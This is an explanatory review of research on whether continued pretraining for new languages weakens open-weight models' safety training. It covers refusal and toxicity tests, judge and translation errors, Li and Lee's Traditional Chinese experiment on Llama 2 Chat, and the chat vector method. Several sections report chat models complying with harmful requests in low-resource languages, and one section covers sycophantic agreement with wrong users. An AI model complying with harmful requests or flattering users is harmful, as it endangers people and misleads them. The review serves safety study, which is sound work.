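# Does continued pretraining for new languages erode a model's safety training?

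## Safety training, language adaptation and how loss is measured

Many open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, learned mostly from English text. Developers who want such a model to work in Basque, Thai, Hindi or Turkish usually train an existing one further, and any such training counts as language adaptation. The most common method is continued pretraining, in which the model does more of the next-word prediction it was originally trained on, now using raw text in the new language (the target language). The worry is that this extra training also weakens the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which it acquired mostly from English examples.

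Whether continued pretraining erodes safety training depends on which checkpoint, or saved version, of the model developers adapt and what they do with it afterwards. A chat model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can refuse fewer of them after adaptation. A base model has had no safety training to erode, so how often the finished model refuses will depend mostly on its later training. Even before adaptation, many chat models refuse harmful requests much less often in smaller languages than in English, so a bad safety score in the target language may not be a result of the adaptation.

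### From base model to chat model

Every chat model begins as a base model, which its developers train on an enormous body of text with one task, to predict the next piece of a word from everything before it. A base model can continue a recipe or a threatening letter equally well, but it does not reliably respond to a question with an answer. *The Language Barrier* (2024), an early study of safety across languages, tested the base version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The model followed only 33.0% of requests in high-resource languages (those with plenty of text online) and 24.8% in low-resource ones.

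Post-training comes next. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, and it learns the format of a conversation. In preference training, they collect judgements about which of two answers is better and adjust the model towards the better one. Either stage can include harmful requests for which the good answer is a refusal, and this part is the safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) traces a chat model's safety properties to these stages and notes that ordinary fine-tuning afterwards often damages those properties.

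Base models already have some behavioural tendencies before safety training, though. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) inserted synthetic text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI at different points in a base model's training, and found that text added late changed the model's behaviour more than text spread throughout. Continued pretraining is late by definition, so the result suggests that a target-language corpus could affect more than fluency, although the experiment tested writing about AI and not new languages.

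A base model can also behave fairly safely when its prompt shows it how. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested a Basque base model with a few example dialogues before each request. Safety was one of the two categories in which it came closest to the instruction-tuned version. Without such examples, a base model has no consistent tendency to refuse unsafe requests.

### Four routes to an adapted model

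The most direct way to adapt a model to a new language is to continue pretraining the base model on text in that language and then instruction-tune it. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) does this for Basque and machine-translates its instructions from two English collections. The smaller collection holds 9,500 examples of everyday tasks such as brainstorming and answering open questions. The resulting model has had none of the safety training given to the official chat version. It will refuse if the new instructions include refusals, but a collection of everyday tasks may contain very few.

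Developers can instead run continued pretraining on the chat model so that, at least in principle, they don't have to rebuild its conversational ability. But raw text contains no requests or refusals, so nothing in the new training reinforces the old behaviour as the weights change. Some developers also add tokens for the target language to the model's vocabulary, and the weights for those tokens have to be learned more or less from scratch.

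Developers can also skip the raw text and instruction-tune the chat model directly in the target language. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compares this with the alternatives for Basque, using three starting points: the base version of Llama 3.1, a copy of that base version after continued pretraining on Basque, and the existing chat version. Harmless instruction data can weaken refusals too, so tuning the chat model directly may not preserve them better than continued pretraining does, even though it resembles the model's earlier training.

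The remaining route uses the chat vector, the weights of a chat model minus those of its base model. Developers continue training the base model on target-language text and then add this difference to the resulting weights. In *DIPLomA*, Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025) applied the method to Basque, Welsh and Swahili. It is appealing for safety because the safety training is added last, so no later language training can erode it. The method needs public weights for both the base and the chat version, and it assumes that a difference learned mostly in English will still work in Welsh. Sarasua and colleagues also built Basque models from the same Llama 3.1 family by two of the other routes, leaving out only raw-text training of the chat model, which makes their comparison unusually well controlled.

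Two models both labeled "Llama for Basque" can have quite different training histories, so whether adaptation damaged their safety training is a different question for each.

### Erosion, absence and non-transfer

Erosion means that later training has weakened a checkpoint's existing safety behaviour. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. The study fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on mathematics problems, sentiment labels and code. None of that material is harmful, yet the models complied with harmful requests more often afterwards.

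Absence means that the adapted model never received safety training. Non-transfer means that the safety behaviour works in English but fails in the target language. For example, *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* describes chat models that refuse a harmful request in English but comply when the user asks in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala or Hausa.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how each outcome would look in a test of 100 harmful prompts. Each cell gives the number of refusals, and "before" refers to the checkpoint that the developers adapted.

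| Invented case | English, before | English, after | Target language, before | Target language, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion (chat model, continued on raw text) | 95 | 70 | 60 | 35 |
| Absence (base model, continued, then tuned on harmless instructions) | 4 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Non-transfer (chat model, adapted without loss) | 95 | 94 | 30 | 31 |

If continued pretraining erodes safety training, the model refuses less often after it. If safety training does not transfer to the new language, refusal rates hold steady through continued pretraining but differ between the original and new languages. If the model never had safety training, refusal rates do not fall, because there was none to erode.

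In the absence case, training started from the base model, not the official chat version, so the adapted model's low refusal count does not show erosion. This case is the easiest to misread because testers will naturally compare the adapted model, which refuses 9 times, with the chat version, which refuses 95 times in English. The difference between absence and erosion won't matter to a user who receives a harmful answer, but it should matter to the developer because the remedies differ. Erosion calls for protecting refusals during training, and absence calls for teaching them afterwards.

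A target-language score of 31 after adaptation is compatible with all three outcomes, so it is not enough on its own to tell which one occurred. A model can also combine outcomes, for instance by losing refusals in English when it never had many in the target language.

### Refusals, toxicity and truthfulness

In a refusal test, researchers send the model a fixed set of harmful requests and classify the replies. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a typical example, compares refusals in English and Somali. It builds on two standard English sources of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. A second language model sorts each reply into one of three classes, and a native speaker checks a sample.

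Such a test can measure both the refusal rate, which counts explicit refusals, and the unsafe-response rate, which counts harmful answers. The two need not add up to 100%, and *RedVox* (2026), a test of speech models, dropped the refusal rate from its main results for this reason. When a user invites the model to endorse a stereotype, the ideal reply is often a reasoned objection, but a refusal counter would score that as a failure to refuse. The test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal.

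Sets of harmful prompts can include harmless ones. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a model rate the 315 English prompts in MultiJail, a widely used multilingual set, and it rated 45 of them as benign or mostly harmless. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card, and answering it is not a safety failure.

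In a toxicity test, the model continues a sentence or answers a prompt, and a classifier, a smaller model built for the purpose, scores the output for insults, threats and slurs. The test doesn't require the model to refuse anything, so it also suits base models. However, the classifier must work in the target language, and it will not flag harmful content that is politely worded, such as instructions for a burglary.

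Truthfulness tests, of which TruthfulQA is the best known, ask the model questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. A falling score can mean that the model has started to repeat common falsehoods or that it has forgotten facts. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), a review of nearly 300 publications, treats jailbreaking, toxicity and factuality as separate topics. Separating them makes sense here too, because a drop in truthfulness after language adaptation is not evidence that the model has stopped refusing harmful requests, or vice versa.

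The same review warns against averaging scores across languages. In its reanalysis of earlier results, Vicuna, an early open chat model, had an average harmlessness score of 69.32 but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

### Judges and translations

Few teams can afford to have native speakers review thousands of replies, so most use a language model as the judge. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise in which government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere tested two open-weight chat models in ten languages and had human annotators review the judge's labels. The annotators disagreed with the judge on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In these cases, the reply usually opened with a warning but then gave harmful content, and the judge accepted it because of the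 warning.

Other validations look better. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge matched two human evaluators on 93.2% and 96.6% of safe-or-unsafe decisions. Yet when they used a judge from another company, one GPT model's measured failure rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. A three-point error matters a good deal when an adaptation seems to have reduced safety by three points, though hardly at all when the effect is forty points. Using the same judge before and after adaptation helps, but only if it is equally lenient towards the original model's clumsy prose and the adapted model's fluent prose.

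Translation adds its own errors. Native speakers who rated 945 MultiJail translations for Zhang and colleagues called 40 poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. In the Bengali version, a request to hot-wire a car had become a question about warming one up. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink had become one about secretly drinking it. Such errors badly distort individual items, but translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a given prompt was in another language than in English. Vij and colleagues advise rewriting names, places and references for each culture, because even an accurate literal translation may no longer carry the original's threat.

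### When the model does not understand

A model's reply can be harmless either because the model refused the request or because it didn't understand it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, separated these two cases in a setting where models can fetch a web page and use it to answer a harmful request. They first tested comprehension by asking models to summarise the goal of each request. Four small open-weight models (3 to 14 billion parameters) recovered 99.2% of the goals in English, but between 10.0% and 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

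The effect on safety scores was large. With requests in those four languages, the small models' rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 52.7%, but not because they refused more often. Refusals stayed near 25%, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. In a related test, the models had to read a page in Igbo or Swahili and reply in that language. Only 17.9% of the harmless answers that Nawal and colleagues audited were genuine refusals. Most of the rest either cited language difficulties or were unusable. The audit was automatic and no human checked its categories, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is too wide for this to change the conclusion that most of the harmless answers were not refusals.

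A model's failure to understand a prompt can also count against it. A muddled reply contains no refusal, so it is marked as a failure if the tester counts refusals, but as safe if the tester counts harmful answers. In a Telugu example from Vij and colleagues, a model answered a question about a man's family with an incoherent paragraph about film stardom, partly in English. Their annotators eventually added a "not applicable" label for such cases, and the judge in *DIPLomA* can call a reply unassessable.

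This is a serious problem for language adaptation, because adaptation is meant to make the model understand the language. In the invented non-transfer case, suppose the 100 target-language prompts produced 30 refusals, 45 muddled replies and 25 harmful answers before adaptation. Afterwards the model is fluent and produces 31 refusals, 5 muddled replies and 64 harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers has more than doubled, although refusals have not fallen. The model has become more dangerous in that language, but its safety training has not eroded. Reporting only harmful answers would not distinguish this case from real erosion.

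### The gap before any adaptation

A model can learn a language without learning to refuse harmful requests in it. Mustafa and Wu give the usual explanation, which is that multilingual ability comes mostly from pretraining, while safety tuning covers fewer languages. *The Language Barrier* reports that further alignment training improved instruction-following much less in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

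Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) provide the clearest measurements for models of the size that developers often adapt, in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in a middle group that includes Thai and Hindi, and 43.9% in a low-resource group that includes Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. Llama's refusal rate fell from 83.5% in the high-resource group to 32.5% in the low-resource group, where Gemma's was still 70.3%. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so their refusals had not just become erratic. The automated judge tended to label responses as refusals when humans did not, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

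The gap is smaller for larger models in better-served languages. The two models in the government exercise stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of their English results in every language, and on privacy they did worse in English than in some of the other languages. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages such as Swahili, Bengali and Javanese.

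The 61 configurations are 16 models, each at up to four settings for the randomness of its output, and 16 of the 22 reversed configurations belong to one family, xAI's Grok. With a single setting per model, 6 of the 16 models show the reversal. Still, the reversal does not look like an artefact. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones, and correcting for incomprehension moved these rates by less than one point. The overall share of reversed configurations was also similar on a second set of prompts, although fewer of them were Grok. GPT models, by contrast, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The direction of the gap therefore depends on the model family, and the paper proposes no mechanism for the reversal.

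Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) report opposite results in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and looked mainly at the models' internal states instead of scoring answers. They defined the English refusal signal as the average difference between a model's internal responses to harmful and harmless English prompts, then measured how much of that signal reappeared in the other languages. For most pairs of language and model, less than 10% did. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Results were similar for literal translations and for prompts that native speakers had rewritten to fit local culture.

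Oppong and colleagues also estimated that the models had, on average, about a 1% chance of producing a standard refusal phrase. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a fixed list of phrases misses refusals worded differently, and they acknowledge that garbled output may have lowered the scores. But garbling cannot explain every failure. In one case Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, which shows its safety training failing to transfer.

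The two studies do not really contradict each other, because one scored the answers of commercial models and the other examined the internals of much smaller open models. Swahili was the only low-resource language they had in common. The small open models matter more for language adaptation, and the answers that Aziz and colleagues scored from such models support the pessimistic reading of behaviour. Aziz and colleagues disagree about the cause, however, because they find that the models still distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally in low-resource languages but often fail to act on the distinction.

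In the African study, human readers found the most unsafe compliance in English from AfriqueQwen, one of four models tested and, judging by its name, a version of Qwen already adapted to African languages. The result matches what critics of language adaptation would predict, but the comparison does not include the checkpoint AfriqueQwen came from, so it cannot show whether the model lost its refusals or never had them.

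## Llama 2 Chat after a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese

*Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li and Lee, 2024), one of the earliest studies of language adaptation, compares an adapted model with the checkpoint it came from. This comparison is missing for AfriqueQwen. Li and Lee trained Llama-2-7b-chat, the smallest Llama 2 chat model, further on Traditional Chinese text and tested it before and after. Other developers were already adapting chat models this way, but few researchers had looked at what the models forgot.

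The exact numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and its chat version answered 99% of Li and Lee's Chinese prompts in English, which a current multilingual model would rarely do. The design is still useful because Li and Lee did not modify the model after training it on the Chinese text. They ran no instruction tuning or preference training and did not add the chat vector as a repair, so any change in behaviour came from the raw text.

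### Before and after

Li and Lee collected one billion tokens from websites and news pages and trained all 6.7 billion of the model's weights on them. Each update used four million tokens, so training took only about 250 updates.

Li and Lee measured toxicity with ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups, some hateful and some harmless. The model received each statement as a user's message, and an English-language classifier judged the reply. For the Chinese half of the test, they translated the statements with Google Translate, then translated the replies back into English for the classifier. Toxic replies rose from 0.22% to 5.74% on Chinese prompts, but only from 0.03% to 0.05% on English ones. The base version of Llama 2 scored 24.80% and 20.30%, so the adapted model was still much less toxic than one with no safety training.

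Truthfulness fell more in English than in Chinese. The model's score on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, fell from 44.6 to 40.2 in English and from 49.7 to 48.5 in Chinese. The base model scored 39.0 in English, so 250 updates on Chinese text removed 4.4 points of the chat model's 5.6-point lead.

The model had not simply become more ignorant. Its score on MMLU, a large set of English exam questions, rose from 46.6 to 49.1, and its score on a Chinese exam set rose from 32.9 to 33.4. Two English tests of school science and common sense fell by 1.6 points and 1 point. (Li and Lee write that nearly all their adapted models beat the original on those two tests, but their own table shows most of them slightly below it.)

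The most obvious damage was repetition. When Li and Lee asked in Chinese about Mexico City, the original model gave an orderly answer in English. The adapted model answered in Chinese but kept repeating that the city was historic and rich in cultural resources. To measure this, they gave both models 2,000 sentences from TED talks and calculated what share of the four-token sequences in each prompt and reply were duplicates. The share rose from 10.3% to 55.2% on Chinese prompts and from 8.0% to 13.7% on English prompts. The repetition didn't come from the new training text, where the share was only 14.1%. The base model repeated itself even more, at 79.6% on Chinese prompts, so the repetition looks like a partial return to how Llama 2 behaved before chat training.

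### Frozen layers and adapters

Li and Lee then tried to limit the forgetting by freezing some of the model's weights, which means keeping them unchanged while training on the Chinese text. They froze the first ten of the model's 32 layers in one run and the last ten in another, because earlier research had found that different layers serve different functions.

In four other runs, Li and Lee froze weights by component. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward module, which then processes each position separately. They froze every module of one type, or everything in the layers except that type, to find out whether either type held what the model had learned in chat training.

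Li and Lee also tried two adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of new ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. An attention matrix in this model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers, while the thin pair has 65,536. They adapted two matrices per layer, adding 4.2 million weights, or 0.06% of the model. The other adapter, (IA)³, learns multipliers that strengthen or weaken individual signals inside each layer, and it adds only 614,400 weights. Li and Lee ran both adapters at the learning rate they had used elsewhere and again at ten times that rate, which made each update larger.

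The table lists the variants by how often they answered Chinese prompts in Chinese. Repetition and toxicity are also for Chinese prompts.

| Variant | Weights trained | Answers in Chinese | Repetition | Toxic replies | TruthfulQA, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | none | 0.95% | 10.3% | 0.22% | 44.6 |
| (IA)³, low rate | 0.01% | 1.10% | 10.9% | 0.17% | 44.2 |
| (IA)³, high rate | 0.01% | 4.05% | 14.3% | 0.11% | 43.0 |
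| LoRA, low rate | 0.06% | 28.85% | 24.4% | 0.79% | 43.6 |
| Attention frozen | 68% | 58.50% | 40.1% | 3.15% | 41.6 |
| Only feed-forward trained | 64% | 58.60% | 40.9% | 3.39% | 41.3 |
| Only attention trained | 32% | 61.95% | 44.1% | 3.27% | 40.8 |
| Feed-forward frozen | 36% | 63.80% | 44.3% | 3.31% | 40.9 |
| Last ten layers frozen | 70% | 76.25% | 52.4% | 4.69% | 40.4 |
| Everything trained | 100% | 83.50% | 55.2% | 5.74% | 40.2 |
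| First ten layers frozen | 70% | 89.20% | 59.9% | 7.12% | 41.7 |
| LoRA, high rate | 0.06% | 90.85% | 62.1% | 7.97% | 42.5 |

Toxicity rose almost in step with the share of answers in Chinese. With a low learning rate, LoRA produced 0.79% toxic replies but answered in Chinese only 28.85% of the time. With a high learning rate, it answered in Chinese 90.85% of the time, and 7.97% of its replies were toxic. That toxicity was higher than when all the weights were trained, even though LoRA changed none of the original weights. (IA)³ kept toxicity below the original model's level but wrote hardly any Chinese. Low-rate LoRA and (IA)³ are of little use to a developer who wants a Chinese assistant, because they kept toxicity low mostly by leaving the model answering in English.

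English truthfulness, by contrast, was higher with high-rate LoRA (42.5) than with full training (40.2), even though the LoRA model wrote more Chinese, so the adapter did protect some truthfulness. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) later also found, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, that LoRA-style training forgets less but learns less. They instead froze the weights that mattered most for the model's English abilities.

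### Erosion or a change of language?

The rise in toxicity on Chinese prompts, from 0.22% to 5.74%, could reflect safety training that never transferred to Chinese in the first place. The original model nearly always replied in English, so its score almost entirely measures English writing, while the adapted model's score mostly measures Chinese writing. Chat training may have reduced toxicity only in English, and the further training on Chinese text may have changed only the language of the answers. The nearly unchanged toxicity on English prompts fits this explanation. Confirming it would require making the original model answer in Chinese and scoring those answers, and Li and Lee report no such test.

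The reported figures allow a rough check. If English answers are almost never toxic, dividing each variant's toxicity by its share of Chinese answers gives the toxicity of the Chinese answers alone. If only the language had changed, this rate would be about the same for every variant. Instead, it is 2.7% for low-rate LoRA, between 5.2% and 5.8% for the four variants with frozen modules, 6.9% for full training and 8.8% for high-rate LoRA. Chinese answers seem to become more toxic the more the training changes the model, which suggests some erosion beyond the change of language. The rates are approximate because the language shares come from the TED sentences and the toxicity scores from ToxiGen.

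Repetition could also explain these results. The variants rank in the same order for repetition as for Chinese answers, so the results cannot separate their effects. If a model keeps repeating a hateful statement from its prompt, the classifier's input contains that statement many times, whereas a fluent model would have moved on to something else. The classifier was also applied to machine translations of the repeated text, and Li and Lee do not report any human check of its output.

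None of these tests measures refusal. Li and Lee warn in their ethics statement that continued pretraining can compromise a model's safety alignment. That may well be true, but they tested only one language and one small model, with a single score for each variant.

The fall in English truthfulness is the better evidence of erosion. The test used English questions and answers, involved no classifier or translation, and did not require the model to write anything, so repetition could not affect the score. All eleven adapted variants scored below the original. The 1.2-point drop in Chinese is small enough to be noise on a test of this size.

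### What a TruthfulQA score covers

TruthfulQA covers only part of honesty. The original paper (2021) introduced 817 questions in 38 categories. The best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for humans.

Those percentages came from people reading written answers. Li and Lee used a cheaper score called MC2, for which the model writes nothing. Each question has a list of true answers and a list of false ones, and the score compares the probabilities that the model assigns to them:

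$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{\text{true}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{\sum_{\text{true}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) + \sum_{\text{false}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}$$

One question is why chameleons change colour. If a model gives a total probability of 0.03 to the true answers, such as regulating temperature, and 0.07 to the false ones, such as blending into any background, it scores 30% on that question. The final score is the average over all 817 questions.

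Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, checked this score, MC2, against human judgement. They had TruthfulQA professionally translated into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish, tested 12 open models and labelled some of the written answers by hand. MC2 agreed with the human labels much less than a language model they had trained as a judge did. It also showed smaller differences between languages. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, MC2 fell from 54.6 in English to 47.9 in Basque, while the judge's score fell from 71.0 to 40.6. The small drop that Li and Lee found in Chinese could therefore hide a larger drop in the truthfulness of the model's written answers.

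Another problem is that TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer. Human readers rated the base version of Llama 3 70B truthful on 58% of questions in Spanish and only 36% in English, which would be surprising for a model trained mostly on English. But they rated only 67% of its Spanish answers informative, against 98% of its English ones. The model often avoided the question in Spanish, which raised its truthfulness score. These answers don't show that the model lacked the knowledge, because a model can output "no comment" for a question it could easily answer.

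Many of the questions are also about the United States, such as one about what the law there forbids people to do to a flag. In all, 529 of the 817 depend on a particular place or time, and text from Taiwanese websites is unlikely to help with most of them. Translation errors may matter less than one would expect. Calvo Figueras and colleagues got nearly the same results from a machine-translated version, although their translator was stronger than Li and Lee's.

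Li and Lee also showed the model six example questions and answers before each real question, so a model that had become worse at learning from examples could lose points without becoming less truthful. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) reports that continued pretraining without any English text damages this ability within the first few steps, and Li and Lee's corpus was Chinese. However, they ran MMLU with five examples and the science test with 25, and neither score fell nearly as much as English truthfulness did, so neither forgotten facts nor weaker use of examples seems likely to be the main cause. The chat model probably lost some of its learned preference for the correct answer over the popular one.

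### Truthfulness in newer models

Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) provide the most useful later measurements in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*. They adapted chat models with raw text in up to seven languages and ran TruthfulQA in those languages, though not in English. Their results differ from Li and Lee's. After continued pretraining, Qwen2.5 7B improved in all seven languages, from an average of 36% to 53%. The newer Qwen3 14B improved in all three languages they tried, although in Telugu only from 66% to 67%.

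Their results for Llama 3.1 8B are much stranger. The table gives its percentage accuracy on TruthfulQA in each language. The last row is for the model after they extended its vocabulary, trained it, and then copied back the original weights for the special tokens that mark conversation turns.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Amharic | Bengali | Burmese | Gujarati | Sinhala | Tamil | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
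| Original chat model | 34 | 43 | 15 | 46 | 30 | 45 | 40 |
| Continued pretraining | 0 | 6 | 80 | 74 | 94 | 0 | 71 |
| With vocabulary extension | 30 | 29 | 9 | 6 | 30 | 27 | 21 |
| Extension, turn markers restored | 89 | 33 | 9 | 33 | 28 | 77 | 53 |

The truthfulness scores must partly reflect the test's format, perhaps because a model can fall into choosing the same answer option every time. Training on web pages is unlikely to explain why one score rose from 30% to 94% after Sinhala and another fell to zero after Tamil. The turn markers are stronger evidence, because their weights contain no facts about the world, yet restoring them raised the Amharic score from 30% to 89%. Llama's average score fell by 14 points with vocabulary extension, the largest drop after language adaptation in either study, but this is weak evidence that the model became less truthful.

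The Qwen results are more believable because they are consistent across languages. Still, Qwen2.5 was initially poor at languages such as Amharic and Sinhala, so some of its gain probably comes from understanding the questions better. That improvement is good for users, but it doesn't show that the model's safety training survived. Without English scores, we also can't tell whether these newer models suffered the kind of loss that Li and Lee measured in Llama 2.

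### Sycophancy and admitting ignorance

Beyond TruthfulQA, there is almost no evidence about honesty after language adaptation. No published study appears to compare how readily an adapted model and its parent admit that they don't know something, or how often they agree with users who are wrong (sycophancy). A lack of translated tests is only part of the reason, since TruthfulQA has been translated into languages including Basque and, in *KatotohananQA* (2025), Filipino.

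*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study on sycophancy. It tested six chat models in 38 languages by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to two prewritten replies, one agreeing with the user and the other disagreeing or refusing. One of the six, Sarvam-M, is specialised for Indian languages. It assigned the agreeing reply the higher probability in 20.5% of cases in high-resource languages and 19.5% in a lower-resource group that includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. The figure was 56.8% in five languages that chat training rarely covers, including Khmer and Lao.

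The low figure for the Indian languages is encouraging, and Shah and colleagues credit Sarvam-M's tokenizer and training data with it. But they did not test its parent model, which may have scored just as well. The high figure for Khmer and Lao is not evidence of damage, because Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, reached 57.2% in the same languages.

Even a comparison with the parent would need care. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) points out that a model may accept a false claim to please the user or because it doesn't know better in that language. The paper therefore checks first whether the model answers correctly without pressure, and then whether it keeps its answer when the user pushes back. It finds that two models with the same overall sycophancy rate can fail for quite different reasons, and that knowing a language well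 does not always protect a model from giving in. Language adaptation could easily improve a model's knowledge while making it no more likely, or even less likely, to keep a correct answer under pressure, and a single sycophancy rate would hide this.

There is even less evidence on admitting ignorance. Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues (2025), in *BHRAM-IL*, tested models for factual errors in English and four Indian languages. They included questions with no valid answer, such as who the Prime Minister of Gujarat is, when Indian states have chief ministers. Averaged over 14 models, the score for recognising such questions was 0.57 in English and about 0.38 in the Indian languages. With instructions in English, Krutrim-2, a model built for Indian languages, scored 0.29 over the whole benchmark, compared with 0.19 for the general-purpose Mistral-NeMo. However, the study does not treat the two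 as an adapted model and its parent. The overall score also covers arithmetic and putting jumbled words in order, so it measures accuracy more than honesty.

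## The order of training in Chinese versions of Llama 2

Li and Lee did not instruction-tune their model after training it on raw text. A developer who wants a working assistant usually adds that step, and must first choose whether to start from the base model or the chat model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried both in *Chat Vector*, using the same Chinese text and instructions each time. They also introduced and tested the chat vector.

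They used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, about twice the size of Li and Lee's model. They continued pretraining it on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from news, Wikipedia, government reports and other public sources. This took 23,063 weight updates, compared with about 250 in Li and Lee's experiment. For instruction tuning, they used about 80,000 requests and answers that GPT-4 wrote in Chinese, plus some translations and summaries of news.

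Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 Chat, but Huang and colleagues could not get its preference training data, so they could not repeat that training in Chinese. Collecting new human judgements would have been expensive. Applying the chat vector takes only one subtraction and one addition per weight.

### How the chat vector works

With θ standing for a model's weights, the chat vector τ is:

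$$\tau = \theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Adding it to the base model after continued pretraining gives:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{continued}} + \tau$$

Here are three invented weights.

| | Base | Chat | Chat vector | After Chinese text | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.500 | 0.510 | +0.010 | 0.540 | 0.550 |
| Weight 2 | −0.200 | −0.206 | −0.006 | −0.185 | −0.191 |
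| Weight 3 | 0.080 | 0.083 | +0.003 | 0.077 | 0.080 |

Chat training and Chinese text both raised weight 1, so the new model has both increases. They changed weight 3 by the same amount in opposite directions, so it has its base value in the new model. If the changes canceled out like this in many important weights, the new model would lose both skills.

Addition keeps the whole chat adjustment, but that adjustment was fitted to the base model's weights and may not have the same effect once those weights have changed.

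Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the idea in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) and called any such difference a task vector. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting change from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Using a random vector of the same size instead left the share at 4.8%, so the direction of the change mattered.

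Another of their experiments is closer to language adaptation. They built a model to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive, using labels only from Amazon reviews. They took the weight change from training on the Amazon labels, added the change from training on raw Yelp text and subtracted the change from training on raw Amazon text. Their smallest model scored 89.9% on Yelp, compared with 88.6% when trained on the Amazon labels alone and 91.1% when trained on Yelp labels. The chat vector likewise combines a skill learned in one setting (English conversation) with training on raw text from another (Chinese).

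Ilharco and colleagues also found that task vectors in image models were nearly at right angles to one another, so they rarely reinforced or cancelled each other. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) partly explains why adding task vectors works: when two are added to a model, its internal features are roughly the sum of the features that each vector produces alone.

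Adding weights may work less well after continued pretraining, which usually changes a model's weights more than chat training does. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports that chat training altered every weight matrix in Llama 3.1 8B, but that the average change was only about 4.5% of the size of the original weights. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) found much larger changes from continued pretraining, and suggests that they may take a model out of the region where adding weights works well.

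Developers have nevertheless kept using the method on newer models. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) applied it to move Llama 3's chat training to the Llama 3.1 base model, and Sarasua and colleagues used it for Basque, Welsh and Swahili.

### Vocabularies of different sizes

The addition only works where the two models have matching weights, and extending the vocabulary breaks the match in the input and output layers. The input layer has a row of numbers for each token, which the model looks up when it reads that token. The output layer has another row for each token, which the model uses to score that token as a candidate for the next position.

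The original Llama's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, including fewer than a thousand Chinese characters. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023), which introduced the first Chinese-LLaMA, extended the vocabulary to 49,953 tokens so that the model could process Chinese in about half as many tokens. The chat vector therefore has no values for the 17,953 new rows in each of the input and output layers, because no English chat model has those rows. The layers in between process the same number of values per token regardless of vocabulary size, so their weight matrices still match in size.

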